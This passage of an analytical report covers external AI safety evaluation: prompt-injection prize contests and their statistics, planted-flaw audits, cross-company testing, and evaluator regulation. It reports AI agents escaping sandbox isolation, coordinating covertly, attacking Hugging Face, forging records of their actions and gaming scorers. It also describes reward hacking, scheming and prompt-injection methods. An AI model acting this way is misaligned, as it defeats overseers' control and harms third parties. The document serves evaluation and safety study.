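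Chen and colleagues don't treat the agents' and humans' scores as directly comparable, because only the agents could improve a method after seeing its score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, so luck raises it. If 150 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average, compared with 1.3 for the best of six.

Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over humans look larger than it was. Its chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' ideas. Anthropic also writes that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

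Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents' own ideas were not very varied, and 98% of their methods against flattery used one published technique. Adding more agents of the same kind may therefore produce many more attempts but few new approaches.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results because Sonnet 5 was now trying to improve the Petri score itself. As a safeguard, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. But if this check relies on what the model writes, it could favour methods that teach a model to recognise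 tests without saying so.

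## Prize contests to break AI systems

The AI agents in Anthropic's experiment proposed fixes for ten failures that researchers had picked in advance. In prize contests, people compete for money by finding failures that nobody has listed yet.

A full challenge round has four steps. An organiser freezes a version of each model and defines what counts as a failure. Attackers try to cause failures, and the organiser rewards those that a judge confirms. Developers use the confirmed attacks to repair their models. The organiser then tests the repaired models with the old attacks and has people look for new ones. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its product, may stop after the repair.

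### Two contests on one platform

Gray Swan, an American security company, runs the largest of these contests. The company says its first, in autumn 2024, offered $40,000 and drew 631 participants. Two later contests led to detailed papers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute sponsored with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Participants tried to make AI agents (models that use tools to act for a user) break their rules, for example by leaking private data or making a forbidden purchase.

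*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller contest that the UK institute and leading developers also sponsored. It covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

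| | Spring 2025 contest | Contest in the March 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Confirmed successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |

In 39 of the second contest's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action the organisers specified. A language model scored whether the reply hid the attack, which is more a matter of opinion. The verdicts were therefore easier to check than most judgements about harmful advice, but harder to check than a claim to have broken a cipher.

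### What 3.2% and 12.8% measure

Participants in the second contest could try an attack, read the agent's answer, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of those submissions succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

The second figure is higher because participants had already dropped most attempts that visibly failed. The first may be slightly too low, since successful attacks count as failures if nobody submitted them. The paper on the spring 2025 contest gives an average of 12.7%, which is close to 12.8% but is a different measure, successes divided by user sessions.

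Both rates depend on who took part and what they chose to try, so neither measures the risk of using these agents. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Participants could reuse a successful method across scenarios and models, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. A contest that pays for more successes will tend to get more of them, even if the models are no weaker.

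The attackers also had advantages that criminals usually lack. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked developers to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is a reasonable guess for typical attackers, but a very skilled one could exceed the average, which includes beginners' failures.

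The risk in use also depends on how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 documents a day and 3% of attacks succeed. If one document in 100,000 contains an attack, an attack will succeed about once every nine years. If one in 100 does, an attack will succeed about once every three days.

The ranking of models is more informative than the rates. Attackers succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. Participants saw random code names, so they couldn't single out a company, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. A model that joins late can still be disadvantaged, because participants have already refined their methods on the others. The organisers of the spring 2025 contest thought this might have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3.

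Even the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over scenarios with very different results. The model faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 in each. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 13, or 35%. Either the model was much weaker in some scenarios than in others, or the attackers concentrated on a few. A list of the 13 broken scenarios is therefore more useful than the average to a developer deciding what to repair.

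### New attackers or old attacks?

Gray Swan has since turned the second contest into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection AI was also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty when it published the report in November. The bounty may be the $300,000 challenge that Gray Swan announced on 20 October in its *Latest News*.

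Most of the evidence that newer models are safer comes from replaying old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on the 13 models in the contest and on two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because 344 of the attacks were selected for having already worked on it. But even if all 344 had worked again, the rest would have succeeded about 37% of the time, still more than twice the rate on the newer model.

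Gemini 3 Pro was much better at resisting old attacks, but most of those attacks were fairly weak. Only 44 of the 2,679 came from successes against Opus 4.5. Those attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A strong new model can therefore do well in a replay that includes few attacks likely to challenge a strong model.

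The same problem affects the benchmark that Gray Swan built from the spring 2025 attacks. At first, with ten tries per scenario, the attacks broke most models in nearly every scenario, including models released too late for the contest. A year later, the attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Gray Swan*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card. By then Anthropic had had a year to learn from such attacks, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against new attackers.

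Tests of Reflection AI's Beam model illustrate the difference between one fixed attack and repeated attempts. Reflection AI tried a fixed attack in two sets of simulated tasks, and it worked in 3.1% and 3.6% of cases. After the company added a short warning to the agent's instructions, those rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Reflection AI cautions that these results don't show how Beam would fare against attackers who adapt. Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that gets up to 200 tries per scenario. Shade's individual attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but it eventually succeeded in most scenarios. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan used different agent software and different tasks.

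In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argues that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security for this reason. Zou works for Gray Swan, which sells the alternative, but Dziemian and colleagues cite support that appears independent. They point to adaptive attacks that got past defences that had a reported failure rate of zero.

Bringing in new attackers isn't enough to show whether repairs worked, because the new group may be better or worse than the last, or may try harder for a larger prize. An organiser can correct for this by keeping an unrepaired model in every round, much as a control group shows whether hidden questions are harder. The table uses invented success rates for a model that attackers broke in 5% of attempts in the first round.

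| New attackers against the old model | New attackers against the repaired model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | The repair stopped only the old attacks |
| 5% | 1% | The model has improved |
| 1% | 1% | The new attackers are weaker or less motivated |

The repaired model might look equally good in all three cases if the old attacks were replayed. The 3.4% and 3.2% rates from Gray Swan's two contests can't replace this comparison either. The models, scenarios and definition of success all changed between the contests, so the similar rates don't show that AI agents made no progress.

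### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 tests. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* dates the launch to 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker covers prompt injection, manipulative design, ideological bias and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task).

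| Test | Among the best results | Among the worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Google's models appear at both ends, so a buyer can't infer much about one risk from another, or about a model from its developer. Small differences also deserve little weight, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models.

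The prompt-injection figures differ greatly from the contest's because they measure success within 15 tries. If the tries were independent, a 94.3% success rate within 15 tries would mean about 17% per try, and 2.3% would mean less than 0.2%. Comparing published rates requires knowing how many tries the attacker had.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters he hopes for a "race to the top" on safety. But a public ranking gives developers a score to train for. Reflection AI used Shade to attack Beam throughout Beam's development, and Gray Swan trained Shade partly on methods from its contests. If the tracker uses similar attacks, developers who practise against Shade could do better on it without resisting other attackers any better.

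### Sponsors, customers and contestants

The companies whose models are tested help fund and shape these contests. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic proposed the second contest and commented on its design. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also co-wrote the paper. Claude models were the hardest to break in both contests. A company that knows what kind of scenario to expect has an advantage, even if nobody intends to favour it.

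The results give only limited support to this suspicion. Amazon also helped design the scenarios, but its Nova 1 Premier was one of the two weakest models in the replay. Unlike bond issuers, who choose their rating agency, sponsors couldn't choose lenient attackers, and the attackers didn't know whose model they were attacking.

In 2025, Gray Swan responded mainly by involving governments. AI systems judged the submissions first, and experts from the British and American AI institutes could decide appeals. Gray Swan (2025) described the American institute's involvement as a way to keep the judging fair and transparent. That institute, now called CAISI and part of NIST, also helped with the second contest. On its website, NIST calls such competitions "a unique way" to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Both governments received the full data from the second contest, so someone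 other than the sponsors can check the judging.

Gray Swan has conflicting commercial incentives. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers safety training for their models and private testing by the best contest participants. It also sells Cygnal, a filter trained on attacks that work against current models. Frightening results help sell the filter, but harsh results for a particular developer might lose Gray Swan a customer.

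The company replies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps control of the findings. Gray Swan's ranking of Nvidia's Nemotron as last for prompt injection supports this, since the two companies developed 12 of the tracker's tests together. But self-funding doesn't remove the conflict of interest when the money comes from a business that sells to the companies it ranks. According to the digest of Anthropic's system card, Gray Swan and Anthropic also worked together to correct grading errors in the spring 2025 benchmark. The corrections may well have been right, but a developer shouldn't be the only outsider allowed to propose them.

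### Attacks that stay private

Gray Swan published 95 attacks from the second contest, about 1% of those that succeeded. All 95 worked on Qwen, and none worked on any closed model. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. A bounty's terms can be stricter and forbid participants from publishing what they found.

Withholding successful attacks, such as the 44 on Opus 4.5, keeps them from criminals. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts used to rank closed models, and a developer may not learn of an attack on a rival's model that would also work on its own.

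The organisers did publish the scenarios and the scoring software, and they offer to run the full set of attacks on request. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* quotes Nick Winter of Gray Swan saying that the field needs evidence that others can verify and challenge. For closed models, that verification currently depends on two government institutes that have the full data. The institutes could do more for public confidence by rejudging a random sample of the attacks and publishing how often they disagree with the original judgments.

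### What prizes leave out

In spring 2025, prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Paying for each success encourages participants to repeat what works. If each success pays $5, a participant with a method that succeeds 20 times an hour can earn $100 an hour by reusing it. If an hour spent looking for a new kind of flaw has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the new flaw would have to pay $2,000 for the search to earn as much on average.

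In the second contest, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Together they are valuable evidence of a shared weakness, but they amount to one discovery.

Prizes for the first break encourage participants to find new attacks instead of repeating known ones, and so do new scenarios in each round. In *Test Safety at Scale*, Gray Swan claims that its challenges reward "what's novel". Another solution is to measure the cost of an attack instead of counting successes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards reliably. Repeating a known attack doesn't change that amount, but a new, cheaper attack would lower it.

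Prize contests have more difficulty rewarding people who find slow failures. In the second contest, each attack had to work within a single turn of the conversation, and a judge had to recognise the harm from that turn. If a model misled its user over several weeks, or did slightly worse work on safety research, participants would have no such turn to submit. Those who looked for this behaviour would probably earn less than those who looked for failures that show up quickly.

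OpenAI tried a more open format in August 2025, offering $500,000 for new vulnerabilities in two of its open-weight models and having a panel judge the entries. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the invitation but asked who decides which risks and what evidence count. She pointed out that OpenAI wanted flaws nobody had reported before but did not make clear which ones it already knew about or had fixed. A panel can recognise a subtle failure that a program would miss, but it gives the company that appoints it more discretion than a fixed definition of success does.

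Prize contests also pay only for the flaws that people find. If attackers report none in a scenario, the model may be safe there, or the attackers may have spent their time on scenarios where they could succeed faster. Planting known flaws would show how often attackers miss them.

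## Several teams examining the same model

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a flaw in a language model, and four teams searched for it without knowing what it was.

Planting a flaw in a model tests the evaluators, because a team that reports nothing has missed the flaw. In an ordinary evaluation, when a team reports nothing, nobody knows whether the model has no flaw or the team missed one.

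Suppose an organiser plants 20 different flaws in 20 copies of a model, and a team finds 12 of them. The team then examines an ordinary model that has a 50% chance of having a flaw of this kind, and finds nothing. If the team never raises false alarms, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to about 29% (0.4 ÷ 1.4). If the team had found only 4 of the 20 planted flaws, finding nothing in the ordinary model would lower the probability only to 44%.

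A single planted flaw is a rough test. If five teams search for it and all succeed, their methods might still work only 55% of the time, because at that rate all five would succeed about once in 20 tries. A planted flaw may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident in training. A team that knows there is a flaw will keep looking until it has something to report, so the organiser should include some models with nothing planted.

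An organiser can also use planted flaws to measure how much access matters. If teams that can study a model's training data find the flaw, and teams that can only talk to the model don't, developers have a reason to grant more access. With only a few teams, though, the effect of access is hard to separate from differences in skill. Assigning access at random would help, as would having each team examine several models, with a different kind of access to each.

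The same idea works for testing tools, as with the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark when it recognises a test.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models are now old. Each company compared the results with those of its own models.

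Each company used the other's public programming interface, with some safety filters switched off. OpenAI had slightly more access because it could read and quote Claude's written reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that required seeing a model's private reasoning.

| Area | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more than Claude did; o3 and Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious | o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Claude did; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst |
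| Refusals | o3 often refused without good reason in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |
| Scheming and sabotage | Claude models were better at hidden sabotage, mostly because they used the test's tools better | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

Both companies found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than o3 to help with harmful requests. This is the most convincing result of the exercise, because the two companies used different methods and OpenAI had no incentive to make its own models look bad.

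Anthropic found o4-mini more willing to help with harmful requests than the Claude models, while OpenAI found it better at resisting them. The difference probably comes from how they tested it. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, and Claude was most vulnerable to versions that asked how people did something in the past. Anthropic held long conversations in which the model's instructions could encourage it to cooperate. A model may refuse a disguised request but comply with a plain one if its instructions seem to allow it. The gap in OpenAI's test may also be small, because OpenAI read many of the answers and attributed most of the difference between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models to mistakes by its automatic grader.

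Anthropic and OpenAI also measured different kinds of refusal, so their results seem to conflict. Anthropic counted refusals of fairly harmless requests, such as routine computer security work. OpenAI asked difficult factual questions without letting the models look anything up. Claude often declined to answer, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Someone who read only one company's results could easily conclude that the other company's models refuse too much.

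Even Anthropic's own methods gave different results for o3. It did as well as the Claude models or better when an automated auditor started from prepared scenarios and held long conversations, but no better when an auditor chose its own approach and mostly tried short exchanges.

### Home advantage and disadvantage

A company's own tests can be unusually hard for its own models. OpenAI's red-teamers wrote one set of prompts while attacking OpenAI's models. When OpenAI later ran those prompts on Claude, Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected. Anthropic similarly built its blackmail scenarios around behaviour it had already seen in Claude.

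A team's software and graders can make another company's models look worse than they are. Anthropic's test software, designed for Claude, made models type their tool commands as ordinary text. Bowman and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly for this reason. OpenAI's grader made more mistakes when judging Claude's answers than when judging answers from OpenAI's own models. In one test, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination from prospective tenants. Claude Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure because the model hadn't bluntly refused.

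OpenAI found these mistakes by reading the answers. Publishing only the scores would have made Claude look worse than it was, even if OpenAI had no intention of treating a rival unfairly.

### What rivals gain and risk

Rival developers know how to test advanced models, don't pay each other for good verdicts, and bring new ideas. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of unusual behaviour, such as whistleblowing, which went beyond the areas OpenAI normally prioritised. Praise from a competitor is also useful, and OpenAI cited Anthropic's findings about o3 as outside confirmation of its own results.

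But each company also gives its rival a chance to publicise the weaknesses of its models, so if both fear a harsh report, they have a reason to go easy on each other. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this was to avoid major misunderstandings. It could also have let either company press for softer wording, though there is no evidence that this happened.

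The stakes were also low because neither company could have delayed the other's release. The models were already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much coordination. They think developers could reach more evaluators by publishing their tests for anyone to use.

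### Two investigations of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. It had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The agents found a way to use a shared software store as a message board, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

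On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
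|---|---|---|
| Time | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| Events covered | May to July, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems | 26 June to 13 July, and seven agreed questions |
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and interviews with nine researchers |
| Control over publication | Its own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

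The outside investigators' access improved as they worked. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board, picked out 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them, but found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

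OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and six more to the agent that probably produced them.

The larger set also changed what the evaluators found. They learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained these forgeries. The ones they noticed were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They would probably have missed the forgeries if they had stopped after the two days OpenAI originally planned.

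### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that an internal research model drove most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. They also agree that agents with tasks they couldn't solve kept looking for ways to cheat. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

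OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also describes agents continuing for that reason, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions wouldn't stop agents that already have the answer and want to fool the scorer.

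They also give different impressions of how many agents held back. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part and says some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but it doesn't say how common this was. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack and active during it, over 90% quickly joined in. They also found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

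A third difference concerns the test itself. OpenAI says its models had failed every attempt at 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route. If both figures are right and cover the same tasks, the models must have broken into some of those programs by a forbidden route, and OpenAI's scorer would have counted those answers as correct.

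### What outsiders couldn't examine

OpenAI's technical report covers several matters that the outside investigators had agreed to leave out, including OpenAI's response to early warnings. An internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity and traced it to the same hacking test, but staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused mainly on these missed warnings.

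OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrassed it, so this part of its account is probably true. But no outsider checked whether it is complete, or whether OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, as the company claims. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to also examine root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

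The two investigations were also less independent than their separate publication suggests. The outside investigators used data from OpenAI, which drew on their findings and commented on their drafts, but they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, though they say they disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

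METR took no payment for the work, apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that developers might stop inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their concern resembles that of an auditor who wants to keep a client.

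### Estimating what both teams missed

Wijk and colleagues used the messages to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. Two teams can similarly use each other's lists of flaws to estimate how much is missing from their own.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a model and another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all flaws. Its 12 flaws would then be 60% of a total of 20. The general formula is

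estimated total = first team's flaws × second team's flaws / shared flaws

or 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams know of 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

With lists this short, the estimate is very uncertain. The table shows how it changes if the teams find the same number of flaws but have more or fewer of them in common.

| Shared flaws | Known flaws | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both |
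|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Someone also has to decide whether two findings are the same flaw. For example, one team might report that a model obeys instructions hidden in emails, and another might report the same problem with web pages. Counting these as one flaw or two could move the estimate up or down a row.

The formula assumes that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. Shared tools break this assumption, as they did in the calculation with five evaluators. Suppose the model has 40 flaws, but both teams use the same tool, which can reveal only 20 of them. The teams might still find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. They would estimate that 4 flaws remain unfound when the true number is 24, because the estimate leaves out flaws that neither team could have found.

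Teams with different tools can also underestimate how many flaws they have missed if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose 20 of the 40 flaws are easy to find and each team finds 90% of them, while the other 20 are hard and each team finds 10%. Each team will find about 20 flaws, including about 16 that the other team also finds. The formula gives an estimate of about one missed flaw, but the two teams together have missed about 16, nearly all of them hard to find.

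The estimate can also be too high. If one team focuses on hacking and the other on deception, they will find few of the same flaws even if each search is thorough. False alarms inflate the estimate too, since two teams are unlikely to raise the same ones.

The two Hugging Face investigations are a poor fit for this method because they relied on much of the same data. The outside investigators also delegated most of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, so a human had to catch both mistakes.

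The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to what the method needs, because each company used its own tests and graders. But the companies mostly reported broad tendencies, such as flattery, instead of separate flaws that someone could count and match. Teams that want to use the method should agree beforehand on what counts as one flaw, and finish their lists before they compare them.

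Planted flaws can show whether the teams have the same blind spots. If two independent teams each find 6 of 10 equally difficult planted flaws, there should be only one or two that both teams miss (0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6). If both miss the same four, the second team has found no planted flaws that the first missed.

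## The market for AI evaluators and the laws that shape it

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. Developers likewise decide how much most outside evaluators see and for how long. Several governments have passed or proposed laws that would change this, and some of these laws would create a market in which approved evaluators compete for developers' business.

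### Who the evaluators are

Independent evaluators were a "relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry until about August 2026, according to CNBC (2026). Most are small non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Vals AI is a business that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, and large firms such as Accenture have begun to offer evaluations too.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It announced in August that it had received commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Less than a year earlier, METR had asked donors for about $5 million for each main line of work in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

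More money doesn't give evaluators more time with a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. This makes rare failures especially hard to find.

Good test material is also expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark from unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, twenty would cost $1–2 million.

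### Staying on the developer's good side

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face report. But refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan thinks this dependence also leads to the short testing periods and limited access.

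Some organisations depend less on developers. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, wrote on the forum LessWrong that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Buck distinguishes between organisations that produce facts by testing models and those that analyse facts from other sources. An analyst can rate a company without its cooperation, but has to decide how to treat missing information.

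When a company doesn't disclose its safety practices, an analyst rating it can make a best guess, but then a company with unusually poor safety gains by disclosing nothing. The analyst can instead assume the worst, but people inside the company can then dismiss the rating as ignorant. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because it had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible.

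*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing or the access to models had partial independence at most. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows that Kenya ran any models.

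Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator as controlling its grant money but only partly controlling free credits from a provider, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR's donations are a more independent source of support than its free use of OpenAI's models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Evaluators who work inside a company can examine a model before it is ready for release. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that this matters because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests.

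Anthropic said its first embedded evaluators would be staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and that it would pay for their work directly because the matter was urgent. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It thinks funding for such evaluations should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

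A dispute soon arose under these arrangements over what staff may tell outsiders. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up, and worried that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

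OpenAI disputed this. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors, was completing contracts with them and would announce details within weeks.

CNBC's report doesn't establish what the employees shared or whether sharing it broke the rules. The two accounts could partly overlap, because evaluators need information that the company keeps confidential. If the contract doesn't specify what staff may share, they have to guess whether the company will later treat a conversation as cooperation or a leak.

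### The idea of regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets" as an alternative to voluntary access. A government would set the level of safety it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers reach it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations, which would compete with each other and answer to the government. Many proposals call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

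The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces how this idea reached legislators. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a version called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned his proposal into model legislation and, according to CNBC, helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act.

Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can change their tests faster than a government can change its rules. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't write a testing method into law, as does King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

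A market might also increase the number of qualified evaluators. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that most of the experts work at the companies that build the models. They expect guaranteed demand to draw engineers and security researchers into independent work. Freedman runs Fathom, so he isn't a neutral judge, but METR's small staff suggests that the shortage is real.

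### Who chooses, pays, checks and publishes

The table compares the main American laws and proposals with the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Law or pledge | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The Attorney General enforces the law | A summary of the audit |
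| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company that wants an audit | The company may pay, whatever the result | A state agency can end a designation or registration | No duty to publish findings in SB 813; under AB 1405 the report goes to the company |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | A state department approves up to five IVOs | – |
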